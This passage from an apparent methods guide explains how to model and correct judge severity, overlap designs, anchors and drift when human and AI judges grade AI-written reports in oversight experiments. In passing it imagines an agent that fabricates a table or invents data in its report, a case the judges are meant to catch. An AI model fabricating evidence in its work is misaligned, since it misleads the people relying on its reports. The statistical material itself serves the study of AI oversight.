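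The adjustment is also rough for any single report. In the worked case above, the standard error of a judge's estimated severity would be about 0.19 logits if the judge graded 60 such reports once each. The standard error of a report's estimated quality would be about 0.85 logits if three judges graded it once each, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two judges in the table. So an experimenter can estimate judge C's strictness quite precisely and still not know whether report 12 is better than report 40.

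### Whether judges differ, and whether each is consistent

Estimation error would make the judges' estimated severities differ a little even if all the judges were equally strict. Separation reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that remains after subtracting the variance due to this error. The histotechnology judges ranged from 0.51 to −0.35 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.24 and a typical standard error of about 0.10, which gives a separation reliability of about 0.83. A high value is welcome for reports, because it means that the grades distinguish good reports from bad ones, but for judges it means that they are not interchangeable.

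Separation reliability also rises with the number of grades, so with enough of them even a trivial difference in severity yields a value close to 1. The range of severities in logits is more informative. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, analysed ratings from five people who had each rated the same 100 chatbot conversations on six questions about harm. The separation reliability was 0.99, and the difference in severity was also large, at 2.49 logits between the most and least severe raters.

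A judge can also be erratic, for example by giving low grades to good reports and high grades to poor ones. Two fit statistics measure this. Both compare each grade with the grade that the model predicts, given the report's quality and the judge's severity:

outfit = average of [(grade − expected grade)² / variance of the grade]

infit = sum of (grade − expected grade)² / sum of the variances of the grades

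The model predicts the variance for each grade, and it is small for very good and very bad reports, whose grades the model predicts with little uncertainty. Both statistics are about 1 for a judge who behaves as the model predicts. Higher values mean that the judge is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean that the judge is more predictable. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list the ranges that researchers accept: 0.5 to 1.5 as a general rule, 0.7 to 1.3 for a stricter check, and 0.8 to 1.2 for high-stakes decisions.

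Outfit is very sensitive to single unexpected grades. Suppose judge F's grades for 59 reports of quality 1 have exactly the spread that the model predicts, and F then gives a 2 to an almost faultless report of quality 5. The expected grade for that report was 3.95, with a variance of only 0.05. This one grade raises F's outfit to about 2.35, well outside every accepted range, but raises the infit to only about 1.14.

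F may have misread the report, or may be the only judge who opened the agent's files and noticed that it had made up a table. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it estimates the report's quality from the other judges' grades. An examination board can reasonably treat a surprising grade as an error, but in an oversight experiment somebody should reread the report before deciding, because the experiment is meant to measure the ability to catch what others miss.

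Raters can also fit the model well without agreeing with each other. In Niu and colleagues' study, all five raters had an infit between 0.89 and 1.16, but pairs of them gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time.

The residuals, the gaps between actual and expected grades, can also show which reports are hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open-weight AI models grade 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already graded on four criteria. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's grades and another to the AI grades. The two panels agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which summaries had large residuals (0.09). With only the three experts and the seven larger AI judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69 and the one for residuals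 stayed at 0.09.

The AI judges' grades were unusually scattered on consistency (whether the summary matches its source), while the people's were more scattered on coherence. None of the AI judges had more than 14 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the reports AI judges disagree on are the ones experts would find difficult.

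### What the equation assumes

The many-facet Rasch model uses a single number for a report's quality, but a long report can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, it may be clear and well organized but rest on data that the agent invented. Its adjusted grade then combines the quality of the writing with the quality of the evidence, which the reader would rather know separately.

Researchers check this assumption by looking for patterns in the residuals. For example, grades on statistics and methods might both tend to be higher than the model predicts when grades on prose are lower. In the news-summary grades that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed, the four criteria came close to measuring a single dimension. This is an easy case because the texts are short and one of the criteria is overall quality.

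Niu and colleagues concluded that their six questions about harm did not form one dimension, but their evidence is less clear. The largest pattern in the residuals accounted for 27% of the variance, or about 1.6 questions' worth if the six count equally. Their own tutorial sets the threshold for suspecting a second dimension at 2.0 questions.

It is worse if judges disagree about which direction is better. *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments* (Wang and Engelhard, 2019) describes an earlier study of school essays based on source texts, in which some raters marked an essay down for using too little of the sources and others for borrowing too much. Wang and Engelhard analyze such ratings with an unfolding model, in which each rater has a preferred point on the scale and gives lower grades to essays further from it in either direction.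 Something similar could easily happen with AI-written reports if one judge penalizes a report for hedging every claim and another penalizes its competitor for hedging none, and no severity estimate can reconcile these two judges.

**The model assumes each judge has one severity**, which applies to every report and criterion. But judges may be strict about some topics and generous about others, or become stricter after reading a critique. In Sunkavalli's audit of twelve AI judges, severity appeared to depend on the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

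These figures exaggerate the effect. An essay can be in the top fifth because its human score was too generous, and any other judge will tend to score it lower. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on the four sets of English essays, sorting them by one human rater's score and comparing the AI judges with the other rater. The pattern appeared in two of the four sets, was absent from the third and was reversed in the fourth, so an experimenter can't assume either that it will appear or that it won't.

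The model treats each grade as independent evidence about the report. But when a judge reads a report once and then gives five criterion grades, a single misunderstanding can affect all five. In the worked case, with three judges and five criteria, the standard error would fall from 0.85 to 0.38 logits if the fifteen grades were independent. If each judge's five grades express one impression, the standard error stays close to 0.85, but the software will still report 0.38.

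One symptom of dependence between grades is an infit far below 1, because grades that move together are more predictable than the model expects. Infit in Sunkavalli's audit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli took this as a sign of strong dependence, used the model only as a description, and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. Central tendency also lowers infit, so a low value alone does not show which is responsible.

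### Fitting the data to the model, or the model to the data

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that in Rasch measurement the data must fit the model, and that a poor fit is information about the criteria, the judges or the quality being measured. The experimenter therefore keeps the model and rewrites the criterion or retrains the judge, whereas statisticians usually respond to poor fit by choosing a better model.

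In Rasch's equation, a comparison between two reports should not depend on which judges graded them, and many richer models lose this property. Linacre and colleagues tried a modest extension that gave each of their 15 judges personal thresholds. The fit improved and the range of the judges' severities doubled, but the candidates' order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. They preferred the simpler version for examination results, partly because a new judge then needs only a severity estimate, and recommended personal thresholds for studying the judges themselves.

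The hierarchical rater model, which Richard Patz and three colleagues published in 2002, is a more radical change that accounts for the dependence between ratings of the same essay. If ten judges grade one essay, the many-facet model treats their ratings as ten independent pieces of evidence about the student. With enough judges, the standard error of the student's ability shrinks towards zero, even though the student might have written a much worse essay the next day.

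Patz and colleagues split the process into two stages. In the first, the essay has an ideal grade x, which depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the task. In the second, each judge's grade scatters around x:

P(judge gives grade k) is proportional to exp[−(k − x − b)² / (2s²)]

Here b is the judge's bias, which is negative for a strict judge, and s is the judge's unreliability. If the ideal grade is 3, a judge with b = −0.5 and s = 0.5 has a 49% chance of giving a 2, a 49% chance of giving a 3, and almost never gives any other grade. More judges make the ideal grade more certain, but more essays are needed to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the student.

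Whether this matters in an oversight experiment depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. If the experimenter wants to measure the report, ten judges provide more evidence than one, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. If the experimenter wants to measure the agent that wrote the report, the many-facet model can make a comparison between two agents look much more certain than it is, unless each agent wrote many reports.

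Masaki Uto and colleagues' generalized many-facet models multiply the right side of Rasch's equation by two numbers. The first measures how sharply grades on a criterion distinguish good reports from bad ones, and the second measures how consistent the judge is. Each judge also has its own thresholds. In the worked case, a judge of severity 0 gives reports of quality 1 and 3 average grades of 2.98 and 3.71. If the judge's consistency is 0.25 instead of 1, the averages are 2.75 and 3.19, so the judge still tends to prefer the better report, but the gap shrinks from 0.73 to 0.44.

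A generalized model gives more weight to the grades of consistent judges, which usually makes the estimates of quality more accurate. But it measures consistency by how well a judge's grades fit the pattern implied by the whole panel's grades. A judge who regularly catches fabrications that the other five miss would get a low consistency value, and the model would discount the most useful grades in the data. The model also has extra parameters to estimate, and six judges and 60 reports provide little data for that.

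The Rasch approach seems right for reference graders, because the experimenter can retrain or replace an inconsistent expert and can explain an adjusted grade. Requiring the data to fit the model makes little sense for overseers, because an overseer's erratic grading is one of the experiment's findings. Dropping that overseer would make the protocol look better than it is. A consistency estimate can help describe an overseer, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of accuracy.

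### Rankings of 19 summarization systems

Researchers have begun to use the many-facet model on AI-written work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed news summaries from a 2020 OpenAI study that compared 19 sources, mostly language models but also human-written summaries and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest average grade. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted the grades with a many-facet model, two systems trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that the raw averages are misleading, since some systems looked good only because lenient raters had graded them.

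This explanation is doubtful because most raters graded all 19 summaries of every article they worked on. Differences in severity should therefore have largely cancelled out in the original ranking, leaving little for the model to correct.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, so the 19 scales are not linked. Suppose that two systems both have a quality of 1, but raters of severity 1 grade the first and raters of severity 0 grade the second. Each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to 0, so the first system gets a quality of 0 and the second a quality of 1. The adjustment has not removed the effect of the stricter raters. To correct for it, the difference in severity between the two groups would have to be estimated, which is only possible from summaries that share a scale. The other usual way to fix the zero point is to set the average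 quality to 0 in each fit, but then the systems' averages could not be compared.

Some of the change in the ranking occurs even without adjusting for severity. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a model with no term for the rater, one of the systems trained on human feedback moved up to second place among the AI systems. Many of the grades were 7s, and logits stretch the ends of a scale. In the worked case, moving from quality 1 to 3 raises the average grade by 0.73, while moving from 3 to 5 raises it by only 0.24. Small differences in average grade can therefore become large differences in logits for systems near the top.

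The systems trained on human feedback may still be the best, but the reanalysis doesn't show that strict raters had hidden this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept. They tried to add the system to the model as another facet but could not estimate it, probably because each summary comes from only one system. Raising a system's value and lowering all its summaries' values by the same amount therefore doesn't change the predictions.

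The experimenter can avoid the problem simply by putting all the summaries in one model, with one severity per rater, and then averaging the adjusted qualities for each system. Cong and colleagues put the summaries of all 16 of their systems into one model for each panel, though they didn't set out to rank the systems.

### AI judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol solved the problem of the shared scale by anchoring, which means fixing some values in advance. They used about 50,000 social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. They first used only the human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment was and how difficult each item was. Then they had nine AI models rate 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. They held the comment and item estimates fixed, so the AI ratings could affect only the estimates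 of the models' severity and the thresholds.

All nine AI models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning here that they rated comments as hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For a rater at −1.27, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about 3.6 times those for a rater at 0. In a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be closer to the human raters, with a correlation of 0.52.

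A Rasch model fitted only to the AI ratings couldn't have shown this, because it would have set the average severity of the nine AI models to 0 and so hidden the tendency they all share. Likewise, in an oversight experiment with only AI overseers or only human ones, each judge's severity is relative to the group.

An AI judge's severity can also differ from item to item. When Sachdeva and Boudol let each AI model's severity vary by item, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models applied the general label of hate speech more readily than their overall severity predicts, and were generally slower to say that a comment dehumanizes people or calls for violence or genocide. For the four models with the lowest capability scores, reversing the order of the questions cut the odds of choosing the more hateful answer by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Changing the order of a rubric's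 questions halfway through a study may therefore change the severity of some AI judges.

The design is attractive for AI-written reports but expensive. Two hundred people can rate a comment of a few sentences in an afternoon, but getting two hundred expert grades for a long report is impractical. With three expert grades per report, the anchored values would have large errors, and fixing them would treat them as exact. Sachdeva and Boudol also tested only short texts on one contested subject, and anchoring AI judges to human raters assumes that the human raters are the right standard.

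### A large spread in severity and an unchanged ranking

In Sunkavalli's audit, the most lenient AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. This 219-point gap averages 44 points on each of the five criteria, which are graded in steps of 40. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe AI judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The largest gap among eleven judges will usually exceed the gap between two, so this comparison favours the human raters. By standard deviation, a fairer measure, the AI judges still differed 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

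Yet the twelve judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation does not change if a judge lowers every score by the same amount, so it does not measure severity. Someone who chose an AI judge by its correlation with expert grades could pick the most lenient or the most severe one.

The human scores came from online platforms that correct practice essays, and the dataset does not identify the raters, so it is uncertain how severe each AI judge is compared with a good human examiner. This doesn't affect the 219-point difference between the judges. The prompt is a more serious limitation, because rewording the rubric changed the judges' order of severity considerably in English, though it left the order mostly intact in Portuguese.

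Sunkavalli then tested whether correcting for severity would change which AI judge looks best. He ranked the judges by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and, unlike a correlation, is partly sensitive to severity. He estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, corrected the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029. Random corrections produced reversals of up to 0.107 often enough that all sixteen could be chance.

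This null result is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge. The twelve judges' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, and the test could only detect a reversal larger than half of that range. The test also covered only the ranking of judges, and severity can change the ranking of essays when different essays go to different judges.

The audit didn't need the Rasch model to rank the judges by severity. Because every judge had scored every essay, the plain averages gave the same order. The Portuguese and English scores and all the additional checks cost about $460 in AI model fees. With AI judges, it will often be cheaper to collect every grade than to argue about whether a statistical model has corrected for the missing ones. That isn't an option with human judges who need two hours per report.

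## Assigning judges to reports, anchor reports and drift

The experimenter decides who grades which report, and under which protocol, before grading begins. A good plan makes the judges' severity cancel out of the comparison, while a poor one can leave an error that no statistical model can remove afterwards.

### When severity cancels

If judges A, B and C grade all 60 reports alone, while D, E and F grade all 60 with the critique, the average grade under each protocol includes the average severity of its own three judges. In the invented experiment, severity has a variance of 0.08, so differences in severity alone give the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of √(0.08/3 + 0.08/3), or 0.23 of a grade, even if the critique has no effect. Adding reports doesn't reduce this variation.

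Now suppose that A, B and C grade reports 1–30 without the critique and 31–60 with it, while D, E and F do the opposite. If F is half a grade too strict, F lowers the average for both protocols by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Each report gets three grades under each protocol, so differences in quality between reports cancel too. No judge reads the same report twice.

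Both plans take 360 grades. In the second, the judges' disagreements about particular reports leave the comparison with a standard deviation of only about 0.05, against 0.24 in the first. With separate groups, the experimenter would need about 60 judges per protocol to bring the contribution of severity down to 0.05. (These figures leave out differences in how judges respond to the critique, which neither plan removes.)

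The many-facet Rasch model can't separate the judges' severity from the effect of the critique under the first plan. If D, E and F give lower grades, either explanation fits the data equally well. The experimenter could have all six judges grade 12 extra reports alone and use those grades to estimate their severity. This would take 72 more grades, and because the estimates would contain errors, severity would still contribute about 0.12 to the standard deviation of the comparison.

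Severity cancels out of average grades, but not necessarily out of measures of accuracy. If one judge is half a grade too generous, another is half a grade too strict, and the critique lowers both their grades by half a grade, the first judge becomes exactly right and the second a full grade too low. Their average distance from the reference grade is still half a grade, even though the critique changed both grades. This is a reason to report whether judges are too high or too low as well as how far off they are.

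### Connecting the judges

Comparing individual reports or judges requires estimates of judges' severity, and the Rasch model needs judges to grade some of the same reports to estimate it. Suppose judges A and B grade reports 1–20, C and D grade 21–40, and E and F grade 41–60. If the first 20 reports get low grades, we can't tell from the grades whether A and B are strict or the reports are poor.

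Several other plans avoid this with the same total grading time. The table shows how precisely each plan estimates the difference in severity between two judges, assuming two hours per grade. If two judges share n reports, the error variance of that estimate is 2 × 0.24 / n. Judges who share no reports are compared through other judges, and the errors of those comparisons add up.

| Plan | Who grades what | Total hours | Standard error of the difference in severity |
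|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every judge grades all 60 reports | 720 | 0.09 |
| Chain | A and B share ten reports, B and C share the next ten, and so on round to F and A | 240 | 0.20 for neighbours, up to 0.27 for others |
| Spiral | Each of the 15 possible pairs of judges shares four reports | 240 | 0.20 |
| Anchor set | All six judges grade the same 12 reports, and one judge grades each of the other 48 | 240 | 0.20 |
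| Separate pairs | A and B share 20 reports, C and D share 20, E and F share 20 | 240 | 0.15 within a pair, unknown between pairs |

The complete plan takes each judge 120 hours, and each of the other plans takes 40. The difference in severity between two randomly chosen judges has a standard deviation of about 0.40 of a grade, so a standard error of 0.20 is useful but leaves considerable uncertainty.

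Without the last link in the chain, the reports shared by F and A, those two judges would be connected only through the other four, and the standard error would rise from 0.20 to 0.49. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of how people rate dance tracks, used a similar closed chain with 99 raters. Each rated four samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. All the raters are connected, but raters 1 and 50 are compared through 48 other people.

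In the spiral, every judge can be compared directly with every other. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* similarly recommends that, in clinical examinations, at least two raters assess each examinee and the combinations of raters change several times.

The spiral does better than the chain in the table, but DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found slightly smaller standard errors when raters shared many examinees with two colleagues than when they shared one examinee with each of many colleagues. This may be because Rasch programs often calculate a judge's standard error as if all the other estimates were exact, which leaves out the error that builds up along a chain. When most of the work gets only one grade, DeMars and colleagues recommend having all raters grade the same linking set.

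The spiral also works well for comparing protocols. A and B share four reports. A can grade two of them alone while B grades the same two with the critique, and they can swap roles for the other two. If every pair does this, each judge grades ten reports under each protocol, so differences in severity cancel out. The standard deviation of the comparison is about 0.09 for 240 hours of grading, versus 0.24 for 720 hours with two separate groups.

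If the judges have already graded in separate groups, the experimenter can still use group anchoring, which assumes that the groups' reports were equally good on average and fixes the averages at the same value. In the invented experiment, two random sets of 20 reports would differ in average quality by about 0.18 of a grade, so the assumption is tolerable if the experimenter assigned the reports at random and hard to defend otherwise. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method on simulated data and on 13 raters' grades for 75 high-school musical performances. Group anchoring generally estimated student ability about as well as partially connected designs did, but its estimates of rater severity were less stable. It is therefore a poor choice when the judges are overseers and the experiment is meant to measure them.

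### How much overlap is enough

Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, by Linacre, shows how few ratings the Rasch model can work with. In the complete plan, 12 judges grade three essays by each of 32 students, which makes 1,152 ratings. A linked plan needs 180. A minimal plan needs only 96, with one judge grading each essay and a different judge for each of a student's three essays.

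The minimal plan connects judges through the students, which works only if a student's ability is the same for all three essays. The equivalent for AI-written work would be to connect judges through the agent that wrote the reports, but the judges' severity estimates would then include some of the agent's uneven performance across topics. It is safer to connect judges by having them grade some of the same reports. The minimal plan also has low precision, as Winsteps acknowledges.

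Recommendations on the amount of overlap vary and often have little evidence to support them. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that Linacre suggested at least five common raters and five common tasks to link two tests, but gave no basis for this. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a study of clinical examinations, cites guidance that 7% of the data is enough for linking and calls the evidence for it very sparse.

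The best-known evidence on linking set size is a simulation by Wind and Jones (2018), *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*. Estimates based on three, six or eight linking performances per rater correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. However, another study by Wind and colleagues found that estimates became steadily less consistent with fewer linking performances.

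Three shared reports would be far too few in the invented experiment. The standard error of the difference in severity between two judges would be 0.40, as large as the typical difference. Subtracting the estimated difference would replace one error with another of the same size, and with fewer than three shared reports the adjusted grades would on average be worse than the raw ones. Results from simulated raters may not carry over to six people who each give one overall grade to a few long reports, because simulated raters follow the model exactly and may supply many more ratings.

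Wind and Jones also found that a small link affected estimates of rater severity more than estimates for examinees and tasks. An experimenter who mainly wants to rank reports can therefore manage with less overlap than one who wants to know which overseers are strict. A second simulation study, *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* (Wind and Jones, 2019), found that researchers could detect rater effects under each of three incomplete designs, but the sensitivity of the indicators depended on the design, the type of effect and the proportion of raters who showed it.

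For ratings of AI output, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five judges per item. Three judges for each of the 60 reports would take 360 hours, or 60 hours per judge.

### Anchor reports and equating

An anchor report is a report with an established grade that many judges also grade. Anchors make it possible to compare judges with one another, and with an outside standard if experts set the established grades. Equating converts a judge's grades to that standard, and there are three common methods.

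- **Mean offset** adds the same amount to every grade. If a judge's anchor grades average 2.4 and the reference grades average 2.9, every grade rises by 0.5.
- **Linear equating** also matches the spread. If the judge's anchor grades have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reference grades have one of 0.8, a grade x becomes 2.9 + (0.8/0.5) × (x − 2.4). A 3 becomes 3.86 and a 2 becomes 2.26, where the mean offset would give 3.5 and 2.5.
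- **Equipercentile equating** matches ranks. A grade that is higher than 85% of the judge's anchor grades becomes the reference grade that is higher than 85% of the reference grades.

Sunkavalli compared the three methods on the Portuguese essays from the audit of twelve AI judges. This test is exploratory because he added it after registering the study's hypotheses. He used some essays as anchors and measured the typical distance between the judges' scores and the human scores on 400 others.

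| Method | Number of anchors | Typical error on the 0–1000 scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved about three quarters of the improvement that a hundred did, which is encouraging when an anchor takes two hours to grade. Linear equating did slightly better than the mean offset, but their intervals overlap almost entirely. Equipercentile equating did worse because it estimates the whole relationship between two sets of scores, and it partly fitted the peculiarities of the anchors. In principle, it would be the best method for a judge who is lenient with weak essays and harsh with strong ones.

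Most of the error remained under every method, because the judges and the human raters disagreed a great deal about individual essays. Some of the error may also come from the human scores, since each essay had only one set.

The effect on pass-or-fail results was still large. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failing scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting its scores by the mean offset from 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the share that passed despite a failing human score rose from 1% to 16%. The calibrated judge therefore still disagreed with the human result on 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concluded that no judge in the panel was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

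An offset estimated on one task may also be wrong for another. When eleven of the judges graded Portuguese essays with a single overall score instead of five criterion scores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Anchors should therefore use the same rubric and the same kind of report as the main study.

Researchers disagree about which scores the anchors should have. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) studied a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English in which every rater graded the same six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Every set of benchmarks she tried connected the raters, but high-scoring tapes gave the most stable link and low-scoring tapes the least stable. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large set that covers the full range of scores.

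Anchors that cover the full range of quality seem better for grading AI-written reports, at least if the experimenter plans to use linear equating, because anchors of nearly equal quality can't show how widely a judge spreads the grades. Anchors with planted flaws instead test whether judges catch errors.

Judges may also treat anchors differently from other work. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* describes school principals who use only part of the scale when rating their own teachers, but are less likely to do so when rating the teaching performances that serve as anchors. An offset estimated from the anchors may then be wrong for the other reports. Mixing the anchors in with the other reports, without telling the judges which ones they are, probably helps.

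Equating, like any adjustment for severity, is appropriate for reference graders and the AI judges that stand in for them. If overseers' grades are equated, the experimenter should also report the unadjusted grades.

### Drift and order in human grading

An offset is only useful while the judge's severity stays the same. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 raters who graded the writing of 8,285 primary-school students over seven days. The raters graded the first day's work again at the end. The severity of ten raters differed significantly between the first and last days, and Congdon and McQueen questioned the practice of estimating each rater's severity once and using that estimate to adjust every score.

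Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, analysed monitoring data from England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant evidence that raters as a group became stricter or more lenient over time, but the severity of individual raters was unstable. If that is typical, a panel's average severity is more stable than any one judge's, and anchor reports graded only at the start will not show how severe some judges are by the end.

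Statisticians can build drift into the model. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* treats each rater's severity in each period as dependent on their severity in the period before. This requires more parameters, but a judge who grades 20 long reports provides little data for each period.

It is more practical to arrange the grading so that drift affects both protocols equally. If every judge grades alone for the first two weeks and with the critique for the next two, any drift will be mixed into the measured effect of the critique. Alternating the protocols daily largely removes this problem, but a judge who has read ten critiques may start to look for the same flaws when grading alone, which would make the critique seem less useful than it is.

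Another plan is for all six judges to grade reports 1–30 alone. A, B and C then grade reports 31–60 with the critique, while D, E and F continue alone. The experimenter compares how much the two groups' average grades changed. Each judge's severity cancels because it affects both halves, and any drift that the judges share cancels between the groups. No judge sees a critique before grading alone. In the invented experiment, the comparison would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, twice that of the plan where every judge alternates but less than half that of separate groups. The plan doesn't remove drift specific to one judge.

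The order of the reports can matter too. Hales and Tokar (1975) found a contrast effect, in which answers to an essay question got higher grades when they followed poor answers than when they followed good ones. Attali (2011), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, found the opposite among professional raters in a large testing program, whose grades moved towards the one they had just given. It is therefore hard to predict the direction of the error in a given study. If all six judges read the reports in the same order, the report after a very poor one gets the same boost or penalty from everybody, and averaging the judges' grades won't remove it. If each judge reads them in a separate random order, the errors vary between judges and averaging reduces them.

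An AI judge that receives each report in a separate call has no previous report to compare it with. This advantage disappears if the experimenter puts several reports into one prompt to save money.

### New versions of an AI judge

An AI judge can also change suddenly when its developer replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared the scores that older and newer models gave to the same 977 Portuguese essays.

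| Change of model | Change in average score (0–1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within one family. Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, so the size of one update doesn't help predict the next. The judges ran on one commercial platform, and its software could account for some of the change.

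Suppose an AI judge graded one protocol's reports in the spring with Sonnet 4.5 and the other protocol's in the summer with Sonnet 4.6. Even if the reports were equally good, the second set would score 133 points lower on this scale. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays removed this false decline on average but left an error of up to about 13 points in either direction. Grading both sets of reports at the same time with the same version avoids the problem.

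Agreement with the human scores changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that some updates would change a judge's severity but not its agreement, so an experimenter who monitored only agreement would miss the change. Agreement was still a less efficient warning. With 20 essays, a check on agreement had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point change, and it couldn't show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

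A check on severity did better. The experimenter has the old and new versions grade the same anchors, takes the difference for each anchor and tests whether the average difference is zero. In the audit, the differences for individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. If the standard deviation is 60 points, the average over 20 anchors has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 45 points is easy to detect and a change of 19 is not. With 20 anchors, the check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, but the smallest change needed about 100 anchors. False alarms occurred in about 5% of tests.

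The check compares averages, so it can miss a change that matters. A new version might penalize unsupported claims more and weak statistics less, with no change in its average. Running the check separately for each criterion would catch this case. Anchors that cover the main kinds of flaw in the reports would also help.

The experimenter also needs the old version's grades, but that version may no longer be available. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable midway through the audit after its provider restricted access. Sunkavalli was sending a fixed set of 12 essays to every judge at intervals, and found the problem when all 12 requests failed. Grading the anchors at the start of a study and keeping the results costs almost nothing with an AI judge.

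The same check takes far more time with human judges. If each of the six judges graded 20 anchors twice, this alone would take 480 hours, twice as long as the whole spiral plan, and the judges might remember their first grades. Giving each judge five anchors early in the study and five different ones late, all with established grades, would take 120 hours in total. Even if the established grades were exact, the estimate of one judge's drift would have a standard error of 0.31 of a grade, which is too large to be of much use. The standard error for the panel's average drift would be 0.13.

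## Central tendency and unequal use of the rating scale

Adding a constant to a judge's grades corrects them only if the judge is equally strict about good and bad reports. A judge may instead be too generous to bad reports and too harsh on good ones, or rarely use some of the grades. The judge's average can then be right while many individual grades are wrong.

Extreme grading, the opposite of central tendency, is the overuse of both ends of the scale. Restriction of range is more general than central tendency because the grades can bunch around any point on the scale, though Eckes, in *Rater effects*, uses the term for bunching away from the middle. *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* describes three writing instructors at a private university in Kuwait who graded 109 exam essays on a scale up to 100 and gave 70 and 80 more often than other scores. This may be restriction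 of range, but the essays may also have deserved similar scores because the students were on the same course.

### Each judge's own thresholds

Giving each judge their own thresholds lets the many-facet Rasch model describe how that judge uses the scale. The gap between two neighbouring thresholds is the range of quality over which the grade between them is the most likely one. If judge A has thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, a 3 is A's most likely grade for reports of quality 0 to 1. If judge B has thresholds of −3, 0 and 3, that range is 0 to 3. For a report of quality 2, A's most likely grade is therefore a 4 and B's is a 3, although both judges have a severity of 0.

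| Grade | Judge A (−1, 0, 1) | Judge B (−3, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 26% | 66% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% |
| Average grade | 3.67 | 3.15 |

B gives this report the top grade about a third as often as A does, but B is not stricter overall. For a report of quality −2, A's average grade is 1.33 and B's is 1.85, so B grades that report higher by the same half a grade.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give two incompatible descriptions of how central tendency affects a rater's thresholds. They first write that raters who avoid the highest and lowest grades have thresholds close together, but then write that a large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which means thresholds far apart, indicates central tendency. The table shows that the second statement is correct. Jin and Eckes (2022) likewise explain in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*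 that a central rater's lower thresholds fall and upper thresholds rise. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply the correct rule to their data, where one of the 15 raters of news summaries, Rater 10, had very widely spread thresholds for many of the systems. Many of these estimates are noisy because they rest on few ratings.

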